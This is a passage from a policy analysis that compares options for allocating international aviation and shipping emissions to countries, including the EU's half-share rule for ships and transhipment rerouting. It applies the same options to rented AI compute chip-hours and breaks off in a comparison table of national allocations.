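Richardson and colleagues say that foreign companies operated about 53% of the investment, but this adds the whole Chinese share (5%) to the American share (48%). Most of the Chinese share is for Chinese companies in China, which aren't foreign there. Without them, the foreign share is about 49%. Adding them to the 11% operated by other companies in their own countries makes the domestic share about 15%. The remaining 36% had no identified operator.

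Using another firm's estimate that 54% of the world's computing capacity is in the United States, Richardson and colleagues calculate how much the US government might reach through either location or operators:

$$0.54 + 0.46 \times 0.48 \approx 0.76$$

The 76% result counts all projects without a known operator as non-American. If American companies ran all of them, the result would be about 93%. But information on Chinese projects is scarce, and a fuller count might lower the American share. The calculation also assumes that a dollar of investment buys the same capacity everywhere, although construction costs differ. Some of the planned projects may also never open.

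The review also defines an operator more broadly than the worked example does, including any company that runs a data centre or provides cloud services in it. The review's starting list of American operators includes Equinix, which mainly rents space and power to customers who bring their own machines. A government could require such a firm to disclose its customers or cut off their power, but the firm may have little control over what the machines do.

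Another approach is to count the places where the largest cloud companies offer their services. For *Weaponised interdependence in a bipolar world*, the Oxford researchers Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins (2025) recorded every "availability zone", a group of roughly one to three large data centres, that three American and three Chinese companies had in October 2023. Outside the United States and mainland China, they found 316 zones in 37 countries and territories, 219 belonging to American companies and 97 to Chinese ones. All the zones in Switzerland belonged to American companies, and all those in Malaysia and Thailand belonged to Chinese companies.

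Lehdonvirta and colleagues also tested what might explain these patterns. Countries that imported relatively more from the United States tended to have more American zones. Those with a history of military disputes with one of the two powers tended to have fewer of that power's zones, even after accounting for trade. This suggests that some governments treat a cloud company's nationality as a security question, whereas most ports do not treat a ship's flag that way. The evidence is tentative, because the census covers only 37 places at one point in time, and none of these relationships was statistically significant when the model accounted for other differences between them.

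A later census covered nine companies, adding three from Europe, and recorded which of their cloud regions had AI chips. *AI Compute Sovereignty* (Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, 2025), the paper on this census, distinguishes three ways of asking who has compute: whose territory the data centres are on, whose companies own them, and whose companies supply the chips. The answers differ widely. According to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*, 132 regions had AI chips, of which 26 were in the United States, 22 in China and 27 in the European Union. But American companies ran 87 of the 132, Chinese companies 39 and European companies only six, according to The Decoder's *African and South American countries are almost entirely excluded from global AI*.

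Allocating by operator instead of location would therefore more than triple the American count of regions and cut Europe's by about three-quarters. But one region may have far more chips than another. The United States has only a fifth of the AI regions in the census but nearly three-quarters of the world's AI compute by location. *The geography of AI compute*, an OECD article on the same method, acknowledges that the method shows which types of chip are available in a place but not how many.

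The census also leaves out smaller local cloud companies, government-funded supercomputers and companies' private data centres. A country such as India could therefore have a good deal of domestically operated compute but appear to have none. The census helps identify which countries' companies a customer can rent from in a given country, but it can't provide the chip-hours that option 4 would assign to O or S.

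## Allocation to the country of departure or destination

Option 5 assigns the emissions from each journey according to where the journey starts and ends, regardless of who owns the ship or aircraft or where the fuel was bought. Its three forms assign all the emissions to the country of departure, all to the country of arrival, or half to each. The rule counts the fuel burned on the journey, so tankering doesn't affect the allocation.

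Suppose an aircraft burns 50 tonnes of fuel flying from São Paulo to Lisbon and 54 tonnes flying back against stronger winds. At 3.155 tonnes of CO2 per tonne of fuel, the outward flight emits 158 tonnes and the return flight 170. The three forms assign these tonnes as follows:

| Form | Brazil, outward flight | Portugal, outward flight | Brazil, round trip | Portugal, round trip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
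| All to departure | 158 | 0 | 158 | 170 |
| All to arrival | 0 | 158 | 170 | 158 |
| Half to each | 79 | 79 | 164 | 164 |

The choice between the departure and arrival forms makes a big difference for a single flight, but it shifts only a few tonnes of emissions over a round trip, and most airliners fly back to where they came from. The forms can differ more for ships, which often go on to a third country for their next cargo. A country whose ships arrive from far away and leave for a nearby port would count much higher emissions under the arrival form than under the departure form.

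Allocating aircraft emissions to the country of departure is close to option 3, because aircraft usually refuel before a long flight. The Danish Environmental Protection Agency found that options 3, 5 and 6 would give most countries fairly similar totals for aviation.

### Why the secretariat considered it less practical

The UNFCCC secretariat marked option 5 as less practical in 1996 partly because countries would have to share data. Portugal can record the fuel sold in Lisbon, but its own records don't show how much an arriving aircraft burned on the way. Under the half-share form, Brazil and Portugal would also have to use the same figure for each flight, or the two halves would not add up to the flight's total.

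There was also no method for calculating emissions this way. UNFCCC (1996) considered the option feasible for long flights but much more complex for short ones, because it would require breaking down the fuel by country of departure and destination. It did see an advantage in basing the calculation on actual flights, which could account for aircraft type, route and cruising altitude, while a calculation based on fuel sales cannot.

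Allocating emissions was harder for ships because a ship can fill its tanks once and then call at several ports, so the fuel has to be divided among the legs. The UNFCCC secretariat also objected that the option would take no account of a ship's speed, which has a large effect on fuel use.

The data problem had begun to ease for aviation by 2003. The Danish agency pointed out that Eurocontrol and other air traffic authorities already held reliable flight records, so no one would need to collect new data if those authorities agreed to share them. In a survey of EU governments begun in December 2002, the European Commission ranked option 5 first for ships and second for aircraft, after fuel sales. Austria and Spain, the only governments to rank the options, both put it third.

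### Inventories based on flight tracking

Researchers can now estimate emissions flight by flight without help from the government of the departure or destination country. A team at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology used this approach to compile aviation inventories for the Parties to the UNFCCC (Norwegian SciTech News, *Big data reveals true climate impact of worldwide air travel*, 2024).

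The team identified 36.2 million flights for 2019 from the signals that aircraft broadcast to report their position, using airline schedules to fill gaps. For each flight, a model estimated the aircraft's weight and calculated the fuel it burned along its track. Where a track was missing, the team used one from a similar flight or simulated it. They split journeys with stops into separate legs and assigned each leg to the country of departure.

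The result was 920 Mt of CO2, two-thirds of it from international flights. The inventory covers 197 countries, but only 45 had official figures for international aviation in 2019. The countries without official figures for that year accounted for 417 Mt. Forty-five countries had never submitted a complete figure for domestic and international flights.

Where official figures exist, they were on average 18% higher than the model's. The team thinks this is probably because the model left out helicopters and covered only some private flights. For international aviation, the two sets of figures correlated very closely (an R² of 0.99), but that doesn't rule out a consistent underestimate. The model is therefore better at dividing a known world total among countries than at measuring whether one country has met its target, since an 18% error would be larger than many of the cuts governments promise.

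A separate inventory suggests that the world total is about right. *The high-resolution Global Aviation emissions Inventory based on ADS-B (GAIA) for 2019–2021* (Teoh, Engberg and colleagues, 2024) also used aircraft signals, along with weather data, and estimated a 2019 total of 893 Mt, about 3% lower. Both inventories are weakest where few receivers pick up the signals, including in some developing countries.

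For ships, the best data come from shipping companies. Since 2018, the EU has required them to monitor fuel use, distance, time at sea and cargo for every voyage by large ships using its ports, and an accredited verifier checks each ship's annual report. This resolves the secretariat's objection about speed, because the reported fuel use includes the extra fuel a faster ship burns. According to the European Commission, about 12,700 ships reported 144.9 Mt of CO2 for 2024. That was 12.9% more than in 2023, probably in part because attacks in the Red Sea had diverted many ships around Africa.

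### The EU's rule for voyages

The EU has used the half-share form for shipping since January 2024, when it brought large ships, whatever their flag, into its emissions trading system (ETS). Companies in the system must hand over an allowance for each tonne of CO2 they emit, and the EU limits the number of allowances. As the European Commission explains, the system covers all emissions from voyages between two EU ports and from ships in port, but only half of the emissions from voyages between an EU port and a port elsewhere.

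The EU introduced the charge in stages. Shipping companies had to hand over allowances for 40% of the covered emissions they reported for 2024 and 70% of those for 2025. From 2027, they must hand over allowances for all the covered emissions they report for the previous year.

The rule leaves the other half of an international voyage's emissions to the country at the other end. If every country applied the same rule, each voyage's emissions would be counted exactly once, but half of them have no price when the other country does nothing.

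The EU rule uses option 5 only to decide how much of a voyage counts. The shipping company pays, and the emissions come under the EU's overall cap. A voyage from Singapore to Rotterdam doesn't raise the Dutch national total, so the Netherlands has less reason to object than it would if the UNFCCC adopted option 5.

### Transit traffic and added stops

Option 5 treats every stop as the end of one journey and the start of another. On a round trip between London and Singapore with a change in Dubai each way, the legs are all about the same length, so all three forms of the option would assign about half of the emissions to the United Arab Emirates, even if the passenger never left the airport. If the passenger flew nonstop, they would assign none to the Emirates.

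In the Norwegian inventory, flights leaving the Emirates produced 3.3% of the world's aviation emissions, or about 30 Mt, less than only those leaving the United States, China, the UK and Japan. Adding international flights would change the national totals of most large economies only slightly, but it would substantially increase those of Ethiopia, which has a major connecting airport, and of tourist destinations such as Portugal and the Pacific island of Niue.

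Ships can also use stops to reduce what they owe. Suppose a container ship emits 10,000 tonnes of CO2 between Singapore and Rotterdam, of which 1,000 come after it passes Tanger Med, a large port in Morocco. Ignoring any extra fuel needed to call there, the half-share form gives these results in tonnes:

| Route | Singapore | Morocco | Netherlands | Counted under the EU rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
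| Direct to Rotterdam | 5,000 | 0 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| With a stop at Tanger Med | 4,500 | 5,000 | 500 | 500 |

If all three countries took part, the stop would move emissions from the Dutch account to the Moroccan one, but the total would still be 10,000 tonnes. Because the EU acts alone, most of the emissions it counted would no longer be counted. At €80 per allowance, the charge would fall from €400,000 to €40,000, though the ship would emit just as much.

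To prevent this, the EU keeps a list of nearby ports where container ship stops do not count. A port goes on the list if it is within 300 nautical miles of an EU port, more than 65% of its container traffic is transhipment (containers moving from one ship to another), and its country has no equivalent climate measure. ENGINE's *Extend ETS reach to 600 nautical miles to curb carbon tax evasion* reports that the Commission has listed East Port Said in Egypt and Tanger Med. For the ship in the example, the EU would ignore the stop and count 5,000 tonnes again.

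The list doesn't prevent companies from splitting a route between two ships. A large ship from Asia can unload at Tanger Med and turn back, while a smaller one takes the containers to Spain. The large ship never enters an EU port, so the EU counts only half of the emissions from the short second voyage.

### Evidence of rerouting

In March 2025, MarineLink (2025) reported that the Commission had found no general shift of transhipment out of the EU and no clear sign of added stops in traffic data. According to Agence Europe's *Extension of Emissions Trading System to maritime sector*, the Commission urged caution because the rule was new, data were limited and the Red Sea crisis had disrupted traffic.

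The later *ETS Observatory* (2026) from Puertos del Estado, Spain's state ports body, found more cause for concern in container traffic from January 2023 to March 2026. It estimates that a large container ship sailing from Asia around Africa could save between €370,000 and €476,000 in ETS costs by using a port outside the EU. Since 2023, container traffic between two distant regions that only changes ships along the way had fallen by 51% at EU ports in the western Mediterranean and grown by 5% at Tanger Med. EU ports in the eastern Mediterranean were receiving more of their containers on small ships from ports outside the EU, mainly in Egypt.

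Spain's ports have a stake in the answer. Some of these changes may also have other causes. Shipping alliances were reorganising at the same time, and the study itself treats the Red Sea crisis as the immediate trigger for many new routes. The 5% growth at Tanger Med doesn't show that the lost traffic moved there. The study's main result, a figure of 76% from a statistical model of route choice, is also hard to interpret. One passage describes it as the significance of ETS costs in the model, while another describes it as the share of route changes that these costs explain, which is a different claim.

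The study also finds that British ports gained long-distance traffic as Rotterdam and German ports lost it. The British Ports Association disputes that the ETS is responsible, according to Ship & Bunker's *UK Container Shipping Growth Does Not Prove EU ETS Carbon Leakage* (2026). UK container tonnage rose by 6.2 Mt in 2025, but 5.4 Mt of that was in London, where a new berth had opened. Rotterdam and Hamburg also handled more containers that year.

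Cargo figures can't settle this dispute. Suppose a ship from Asia used to call at Rotterdam and then Felixstowe, and now calls at Felixstowe first. Both ports may handle the same containers as before, but the voyage into the EU is now only a short trip across the North Sea. The Spanish study measures traffic by multiplying the capacity of ships by the distance they sail to or from a port, so it would detect this change, but it would also detect a change made because of congestion. The evidence that companies are rerouting ships is stronger than it was in 2025, but how much of the rerouting is due to the ETS remains uncertain.

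The EU is already extending its list. Europalov's *Bærekraftig drivstoff for maritim transport* (2026) reports that a committee of member states has approved adding two more Egyptian ports, Abu Qir and Damietta, to the matching list under the EU's ship fuel rules. The Commission proposed a parallel update for the ETS in July, according to Europalov's *Kvotehandelsdirektivet (ETS)* (2026).

In the same month, the Commission proposed a wider revision. It would lower the transhipment threshold from 65% to 50%, according to El Estrecho Digital's *The European Commission reduces the threshold for neighboring transshipment ports to 50%* (2026). It would also allow the EU to list ports within 150 nautical miles based on their infrastructure alone. The World Shipping Council, the container lines' trade body, objects in *ETS rightly reinvests more into maritime decarbonisation* that this would penalise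 ports for having deep water and large cranes, whether or not they handle any transhipment. In *ETS, MRV and Fuel EU Maritime Revision Proposal (July 2026)* (2026), Bureau Veritas expects agreement on the revision in 2027.

El Estrecho Digital's *FEPORT reclama que el sistema europeo de emisiones tenga en cuenta* (2026) reports that FEPORT, the federation of European terminal operators, is asking instead for lower costs for containers that pass through the EU on their way to other markets. That would deal with the transit problem directly, but the EU would need to know where each container was going as well as where the ship was.

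### Jobs sent from T and run in H

A computing job also has a place it is sent from and a place where it runs. In the worked example, the tenant sends all its jobs from its own servers in T, and they run on chips in H. The departure form would therefore assign all 50 million international chip-hours to T, and the arrival form would assign them all to H. Under the half-share form, T and H would count 25 million each. H would also count its 30 million domestic chip-hours, for a total of 55 million. O, S and U would count nothing from this data centre.

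The choice between departure and destination matters far more for rented computing than for aircraft, because return flights even out the result and rented computing may have no equivalent. The tenant in country T sends jobs to country H all year, and nobody in H sends jobs to T. The answers travel back to T, but only after the computing is finished. T would therefore prefer allocation to the country of destination, and H would prefer allocation to the country of departure.

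The arrival form also adds nothing new, since it gives the same result as counting by host country. The half-share form does add something, because it gives both governments a reason to reduce the same chip-hours. H could limit the data centre and T could regulate its company, but each would receive only half the credit for any reduction. If the tenant gave up 10 million chip-hours, each country's total would fall by 5 million.

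A computing job could add a stop much more easily than a ship could. The tenant could send its jobs through a server in a sixth country, R, which might delay them by a fraction of a second. If the count used the last server before the data centre, T's 25 million would move to R, or go uncounted if R was outside the agreement. H would keep its 25 million because the chips would not have moved. Rerouting could therefore remove at most half of the total from the count under the half-share form, but the whole 50 million under the departure form.

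A job's starting point is also less clear than a ship's port of departure. The tenant could store its training data in H and rent an ordinary server there to manage the training run. An engineer in T would then send only a short command to start work that takes 30 million chip-hours. If the managing server's location were treated as the point of departure, the job would begin and end in H, and H would count the whole run. If the engineer's location were used instead, the result could change when the engineer travelled.

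### Network addresses, bills and trade statistics

Flight tracking made option 5 more practical because aircraft broadcast their positions to anyone with a receiver. An outside researcher could not compile a similar inventory for rented compute, because computing jobs do not broadcast their locations. The companies involved would have to report the figures, as shipping companies do under the EU's rules.

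The operator could use network addresses to identify the country each customer connects from. This usually works, but the address the operator sees belongs to the last server on the route, so a customer who connects through a relay in another country would appear to be there. Addresses also don't measure how much computing a customer uses. A brief connection can start a month of work, and one that carries heavy traffic may need very little computing. The operator would have to match each address to its record of the chips each job used.

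Billing records are more promising because they would be the nearest equivalent to a ship's fuel reports, and an independent auditor could check them against the data centre's capacity. But a bill shows the customer's address, not where the job came from, and the tenant could pay through a subsidiary in H. H would also have to share the figures with T, the same difficulty the UNFCCC secretariat saw in 1996. The operator might also regard the figures as commercial secrets.

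Governments already collect statistics on trade in cloud services, but these record payments between sellers and buyers in different countries, regardless of where the chips are. In the example, if the subsidiary in S signs the contract, the payment would appear as an export from S to T, and H would not appear. Payments are also a poor measure of computing because they change with the price. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, the tenant would pay $100 million a year. If the price halved, recorded trade would fall to $50 million for the same amount of computing.

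The same problem affects any estimate of the American share of world cloud exports. If an American company rents chips in Ireland to a German firm, the payment can count as a US export. If its Irish subsidiary rents chips in Virginia to the same firm, the statistics may show an export from Ireland to Germany. A country's share of cloud exports can therefore show where sellers receive payment, but not the countries of departure or destination needed for option 5. The World Bank's figure for US cloud exports has the further drawback of including data storage.

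## Allocation by the origin or destination of passengers and cargo

Under option 5, a change of planes in Dubai ends one journey and starts another. Option 6 allocates emissions by where the passenger's or cargo's own journey starts and ends, so the stop makes no difference. Option 7 assigns the emissions to the passenger's home country or the cargo owner's country, regardless of route.

### A passenger through Dubai and a container to Prague

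Suppose a woman who lives in France takes the train to London and flies from there to Singapore and back, changing planes in Dubai each way. Her share of the emissions is 500 kg of CO2 on each of the four flights.

Meanwhile, a container travels from Shanghai to Prague. A large ship carries it to Rotterdam, a smaller one takes it on to Hamburg and a train covers the rest. The container's share of the emissions is 900 kg on the first ship and 100 kg on the second. (The train's emissions already count in national totals.) With emissions split equally between the two ends under options 5 and 6, the results are:

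| Option | Passenger, 2,000 kg | Container, 1,000 kg |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | UK 500, Emirates 1,000, Singapore 500 | China 450, Netherlands 500, Germany 50 |
| 6 | UK 1,000, Singapore 1,000 | China 500, Czech Republic 500 |
| 7 | France 2,000 | Owner's country 1,000 |

Option 6 avoids assigning other countries' emissions to the Emirates and the Netherlands, but only if the final destination is known. The Intergovernmental Negotiating Committee's secretariat pointed out in 1994 that sea cargo for a landlocked country always has an intermediate destination in another country. If the shipping records list Hamburg as the final destination, Germany will count the 500 kg that belong to the Czech Republic.

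Passengers can cause the same problem. If the woman bought a separate ticket for each flight, the airlines' records would show two separate trips, one to Dubai and one from Dubai to Singapore. Option 6 would then give the same result as option 5. This may be why the Danish Environmental Protection Agency listed option 6 among the rules that burden countries with large hub airports, although counting true final destinations should relieve those countries.

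Option 7 needs a definition of home country. The UNFCCC's list refers to the passenger's "country of origin", which could mean citizenship or residence. The choice would matter a lot in the United Arab Emirates, where most residents are foreign citizens.

### Option 7 and the polluter-pays principle

The Danish agency judged that option 7 probably comes closest of the eight to the polluter-pays principle. An aircraft can carry passengers from many countries, and the countries where it takes off and lands may gain little from them, especially if they are only changing planes there. The woman from France chose to travel, so option 7 assigns her emissions to France.

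The agency also expected option 7 to favour developing countries. Under options 3, 5 and 6, countries outside Annex I would count more than a third of international aviation emissions, although many of the travellers may live in Annex I countries.

The Danish agency had no travel data to test option 7, so its figures came from a model that divided 1992 emissions in proportion to GDP. Austria's allocation equalled 3.01% of its national CO2 emissions, compared with 1.48% under option 6, while Australia's fell from 1.97% to 1.17%. These changes reflect each country's GDP per tonne of CO2, not how much its people flew.

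The agency acknowledged that a flight may benefit the countries of departure and arrival and the airline's country, as well as the travellers. A holiday flight to Portugal, for example, brings income to Portuguese hotels, so it isn't obvious that Portugal should count none of the flight's emissions.

The link between ownership and responsibility is weaker for cargo. The sales contract determines whether the Chinese factory or the Czech buyer owns the container's contents at sea, so two identical containers on the same ship could count towards different countries. The owner may also change during the voyage, as the UNFCCC secretariat noted in 1996. A Swiss trading company could own a cargo of crude oil when it leaves port, and an Indian refiner could own it when it arrives. Countries could agree to count only the owner on arrival, but traders might then arrange their contracts so that a company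 in a country without a target owned the cargo when it arrived.

The other objections were practical. The secretariat knew of no method for calculating emissions this way and no precedent in the IPCC's guidelines for tracing them to people or goods. The Danish agency thought airlines might have figures on their passengers' origins, but they rarely published them, and requiring publication could raise legal or competition problems. Travel surveys were an alternative only in countries that conducted them. The agency wrote that SBSTA discarded option 7 because of these data requirements, though SBSTA gave no reason in its own report.

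The Intergovernmental Negotiating Committee's secretariat thought governments would have fewer effective measures if emissions were allocated by passengers and cargo, because the ship or aircraft would not be their direct concern. They could tax tickets or goods, but only in ways consistent with trade agreements. A French tax on departing passengers would not apply to a French resident who flies from London.

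The city of Zurich estimates its residents' emissions from flying but has little power to reduce them. According to SWI swissinfo.ch's *Frequent flying wipes out Zurich residents' green gains at home*, residents flew an average of 10,500 km each in 2024, causing about 3.2 tonnes of CO2-equivalent per person, compared with 2.2 tonnes from everything emitted inside the city. Zurich can regulate buildings and heating, but to reduce flying it can do little more than run awareness campaigns and promote trains. A national government has more powers, but it would still have to apply them to journeys that may start in another country.

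### Splitting fuel between passengers and freight

Unlike options 3 to 5, options 6 and 7 require dividing a flight's fuel between passengers and freight, since many passenger aircraft carry both. According to the Danish agency, freight made up 23% of the weight on European airlines' scheduled passenger services around 2000, and 29% on long-haul international ones.

If passengers and their baggage weigh $P$ tonnes and the freight weighs $F$ tonnes, the passengers' share of the fuel is

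$$\frac{kP}{kP + F}$$

where $k$ is the weight given to a tonne of passengers relative to a tonne of freight. If $k$ is 1, every tonne counts equally. Lufthansa used 1.7, and Air France used between 1.4 and 2 depending on the aircraft. A higher value allows for the seats, galleys and crew that passengers need and freight doesn't. Another approach is to divide the fuel by revenue. Airlines earned about 60% less from a tonne of freight than from a tonne of passengers, which makes $k$ about 2.5. Most airlines simply attributed all the fuel to passengers.

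Take the flight from São Paulo to Lisbon that emits 158 tonnes of CO2, and suppose it carries 210 passengers, weighing 21 tonnes with their baggage, and 9 tonnes of freight:

| Method | Passengers (t CO2) | Freight (t CO2) | Per passenger (kg CO2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All to passengers | 158 | 0 | 751 |
| Equal weight, *k* = 1 | 110 | 47 | 526 |
| Lufthansa's factor, *k* = 1.7 | 126 | 32 | 600 |
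| By revenue, *k* = 2.5 | 135 | 23 | 641 |

If all the passengers lived in Portugal and Brazilian exporters owned the freight, Brazil would count from 0 to 47 tonnes under option 7, depending on how the fuel was divided between passengers and freight. Countries that export a lot by air would prefer to attribute all the fuel to passengers, while countries whose residents fly a lot would prefer equal weight. The choice of method matters most on long flights. The Danish agency found that switching from the first method to equal weight reduced fuel per passenger by 24% to 35% for a Boeing 747-400 on long-haul routes, and by 5% to 13% for smaller aircraft on medium-haul flights.

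The most widely used method in 2020 was an IATA standard that splits emissions by weight. The Dutch research organisation TNO (2020) objected that the freighter version of an aircraft can carry much more weight than the passenger version. A tonne of passengers therefore takes up more of an aircraft's capacity than a tonne of freight, which is a good argument for setting $k$ above 1. Governments would still have to negotiate the exact value, because this argument doesn't determine it.

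### Counting emissions by traded goods

The secretariat's objection that no method existed is now out of date. Luo, Soo and colleagues (2026), in *Global mapping of disaggregated international trade-linked transportation CO2 emissions*, estimated the emissions from moving goods among 65 economies that account for 92% of international trade by volume. They started with trade records for 1,221 types of goods. For each type sent from one country to another by a given mode of transport, the calculation is in essence

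$$E = W \times s \times D \times e$$

where $W$ is the weight of the goods, $s$ is the share that travels by that mode, $D$ is the distance and $e$ is the emissions per tonne for each kilometre or nautical mile. For ships, the team calculated $e$ from the position signals that ships broadcast, with a separate average for each ship type and pair of countries.

The total for 2021 was 971 Mt of CO2, of which ships produced 65% (about 630 Mt) and aircraft roughly a fifth. The rest came from lorries and trains, whose fuel the UNFCCC does not count as bunker fuel.

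This comes close to option 6 for cargo. The records identify the exporting and importing countries, so the Czech Republic appears as an importer of Chinese goods although it has no seaport. But the model uses averages and does not track individual containers through Rotterdam or Hamburg. It also doesn't identify the cargo's owner, so it can't provide the data for option 7.

Its main weakness is the data on mode of transport. The available databases gave the mode for only 52% to 58% of the trade flows, and a neural network estimated the rest. Those estimates underlie 62% of the calculated emissions. Errors matter because moving a tonne by air emits far more than moving it by sea. When the team replaced national figures for each mode's share with regional averages, the world total rose by only about 3%, but the changes for individual countries ranged from a fall of 7 Mt to a rise of 17 Mt.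 Errors in the mode of transport can therefore badly distort the figure for a country with an emissions target, even when they have little effect on the world total.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2021) estimated that maritime trade emitted 746 Mt in 2018. Ten flows between pairs of countries produced 17.2% of this, so an agreement among a few large trading countries could cover a substantial part of shipping emissions.

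Counting by cargo would also reward an importing country for buying from closer suppliers. Options based on fuel sales or ownership would not do this directly. Luo and colleagues calculated that matching importers with closer exporters of similar goods could cut emissions by up to 41.6%. This is a theoretical maximum, since the calculation ignores prices, politics and trade agreements and treats fairly different goods as interchangeable. Distant exporters, some of them poor countries, could lose business.

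### Counting flights by residents

In *Climate footprint from Swedish residents' air travel*, Kamb and Larsson (2019) developed a way to count passengers by country of residence. They started with the number of passengers at Swedish airports and used about 140,000 interviews a year to estimate how many lived in Sweden and what their final destinations were. They then added Swedish residents who took international flights from Copenhagen or Oslo. These passengers made 1.6 million of the 10.2 million international return trips in 2017.

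The average one-way distance to the final destination was about 2,700 km, and emissions were about 90 grams of CO2 per passenger-kilometre. Multiplying these figures gives about 5.0 Mt of CO2 for international travel:

$$10.2 \text{ million} \times 2 \times 2{,}700 \text{ km} \times 90 \text{ g} \approx 5.0 \text{ Mt}$$

Sweden's fuel sales for international flights correspond to only 2.6 Mt. They include fuel for foreign visitors' departures but exclude fuel for flights home and for any flight after a change of planes abroad, so the resident count is nearly twice as high. Kamb and Larsson's headline figure is higher still, at 10 Mt of CO2-equivalent, because it adds domestic flights and multiplies the CO2 from international flights by 1.9 to account for effects such as condensation trails. That multiplier is uncertain, and it is not applied to the 2.6 Mt.

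The two methods can also show different trends. From 1990 to 2017, the number of international passengers at Swedish airports rose by about 240%, while residents' international trips rose by 160%. Sweden was receiving more foreign visitors, and of the two methods, only option 5 would assign Sweden part of the emissions from their flights. Residents' total emissions from flying had been roughly level since 2000, because more efficient and fuller aircraft offset the additional trips.

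The method has limits as a basis for a national target. It applies an average emission rate to all international trips, so Sweden would get little credit if its residents chose more efficient airlines. The researchers also had no comparable data on average distances for the years between 1991 and 2010, so they assumed a straight-line change. Larsson, Kamb and Nässén estimated emissions for 2014 at 11 Mt, but the later report revised the average distance and the emission rate slightly downwards.

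Countries would also need to agree on the emission rate. The Zurich figures imply about 300 grams of CO2-equivalent per kilometre, compared with 170 grams in the Swedish study. A likely reason is that they make different allowances for effects other than CO2. Our World in Data's *Per capita CO₂ emissions from international passenger flights, tourism-adjusted* (2025) uses a rougher method that needs no interviews at each airport. It starts with emissions by country of departure and then adjusts them for tourism.

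### Allocating chip-hours by user or by tenant

For rented compute, the place where someone receives the result is the closest equivalent to a passenger's or cargo's final destination. Of the 50 million international chip-hours in the worked example, 30 million train a model that goes to T, 8 million answer queries from users in T and 12 million answer queries from users in U. The destination form of Option 6 would therefore assign 38 million chip-hours to T and 12 million to U.

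The tenant is the closest equivalent to the cargo's owner, since it decides what the chips do and owns the model. Under option 7, T would count all 50 million chip-hours because the tenant has its headquarters there. In both cases, H would still count its 30 million domestic chip-hours, and O and S would count nothing from this data centre.

The departure form of option 5 also assigns 50 million chip-hours to T, but only because the tenant's servers are there. For the 12 million that serve users in U, those servers are like the airport in Dubai. If the tenant moved the servers to R, option 5 would assign the chip-hours to R, but the results of options 6 and 7 would not change.

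It is debatable which of the two options better fits "polluter pays". A user in U decides whether to ask a question, but the tenant decides how large a model to use and how many chips to rent. U could reduce its 12 million chip-hours by restricting the service in its own market, while T could regulate the tenant's use of all 50 million. A country with many chatbot users and no AI companies would be allocated many chip-hours under option 6 and none under option 7, so option 6 is more useful for studying who benefits from AI and option 7 for finding out who can build it.

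Tenants can also own large numbers of chips themselves. Epoch AI notes that Meta has signed deals to rent compute from Google and CoreWeave. Meta's total use would be the compute it rents plus what runs on its own chips.

Answering queries raises the same problem as a flight with passengers and freight, because one chip can work on several users' questions at the same time. Suppose users in U send half of the queries, but theirs are longer and take 60% of the processing, while U's users pay only 40% of the revenue. The tenant's 20 million chip-hours could then divide in three ways:

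| Method | U (million chip-hours) | T (million chip-hours) |
|---|---|---|
| By number of queries | 10 | 10 |
| By processing | 12 | 8 |
| By revenue | 8 | 12 |

Processing is the best measure of what the chips did, but the tenant would need detailed records to calculate it. Revenue would be a poor basis for services with many free users, because it would leave those users out.

### Training a model before it has users

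A training run has no end users while it is under way. In the example, the finished model goes to T, so option 6 assigns the 30 million chip-hours to T. But the data centre in H also needs a copy to answer queries. If the tenant kept the only copy in H, the destination would arguably be H, even though the training and the queries would be the same. The location of the model file is therefore a weak basis for assigning the chip-hours.

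Countries could instead divide the training chip-hours according to where the model's later users are. If users in U accounted for 60% of the processing for queries, U would count 18 million of the 30 million chip-hours used for training. With its 12 million for queries, U's total would be 30 million, and T's would fall to 20 million.

Nobody knows these shares when the training takes place. The figures for one year would change as people used the model in later years, and a model the tenant never released would have no users to share the total. If the tenant published the model for anyone to download, people could run it on their own machines without the tenant knowing where they were.

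Climate inventories count emissions from making a product when they occur, regardless of how people later use it. Emissions from building a ship count where the shipyard and its suppliers operate, even if the ship spends thirty years carrying other countries' cargo. By analogy, countries could count emissions from training a model in the year it takes place, separately from those of the queries that follow. They would then have to choose whether to assign the training emissions to H, where the chips are, or T, where the tenant is.

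Option 7 handles training more easily, because a training run has a tenant from the first chip-hour. It also suits a government that wants to limit or inspect training, because the model has no users until the run is over.

### Finding the tenant and the users

To apply option 7, the operator in the example would have to find out which company ultimately controls its customer and whether that customer rents the compute on to someone else. For option 6, it would also need the users' locations, which its own traffic doesn't show.

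Intermediaries make it harder to trace computing to its users, even when nobody intends to hide anything. A reseller's customers don't appear in the operator's contracts. A software company may build the tenant's model into its own product, so the tenant knows the software company but not the people using the product. Similarly, a freight forwarder can fill one container with several firms' goods, and the shipping line may deal only with the forwarder. Tracing computing or cargo to the customers behind it would require each company in the chain to report its customers, and someone to check that the reports match.

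The United States has considered making cloud companies collect some of this information. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring American providers to verify the identity of their foreign customers and of the people who own or control them. Providers would also have had to ensure their foreign resellers did the same, and to report foreign customers training large models that could help with cyberattacks. The proposal drew on a 2021 presidential order about cloud customers and a 2023 order about AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025.

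In January 2026 the US House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the Commerce Department require licences for foreign access to controlled chips over a network. According to the law firms Wiley and Morrison Foerster, the export rule that the department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued in November 2026 applies to chip exports rather than remote access. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go into a data centre providing compute above a threshold to companies from restricted places.

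That rule uses a similar test to option 7, but an exporter only has to determine whether restricted companies will rent more than the threshold. A national account would need the chip-hours of every foreign tenant, including those well below the threshold. The House bill and the 2024 proposal also concern who rents the chips, so information collected under either would not show that 12 million of the tenant's chip-hours serve people in U. The tenant could estimate this from its users' accounts and network addresses, but for queries that come through another company's product, it would also need that company's records.

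## The options compared: how much each country would be charged

A government will judge an allocation rule partly by how many tonnes it adds to the national total. A fair comparison applies every rule to the same emissions. *National allocation of international aviation and marine CO2-emissions* (2000), by Van Velzen and Wit of CE Delft, does this for 23 countries, counting the former Soviet Union as one. The Dutch Civil Aviation Authority commissioned the study to inform the negotiations.

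### Aviation in 1992

The Danish Environmental Protection Agency reproduced the aviation results, which come from a model called AERO. They give each country's allocation as a percentage of its national CO2 emissions. Some of them are:

| Country | 2: equal percentage | 3: fuel sale | 4: airline | 5: flight | 6: passenger or cargo journey | 7: passenger's or owner's country | 8: airspace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
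| Australia | 1.14 | 2.85 | 2.28 | 2.86 | 1.97 | 1.17 | 1.39 |
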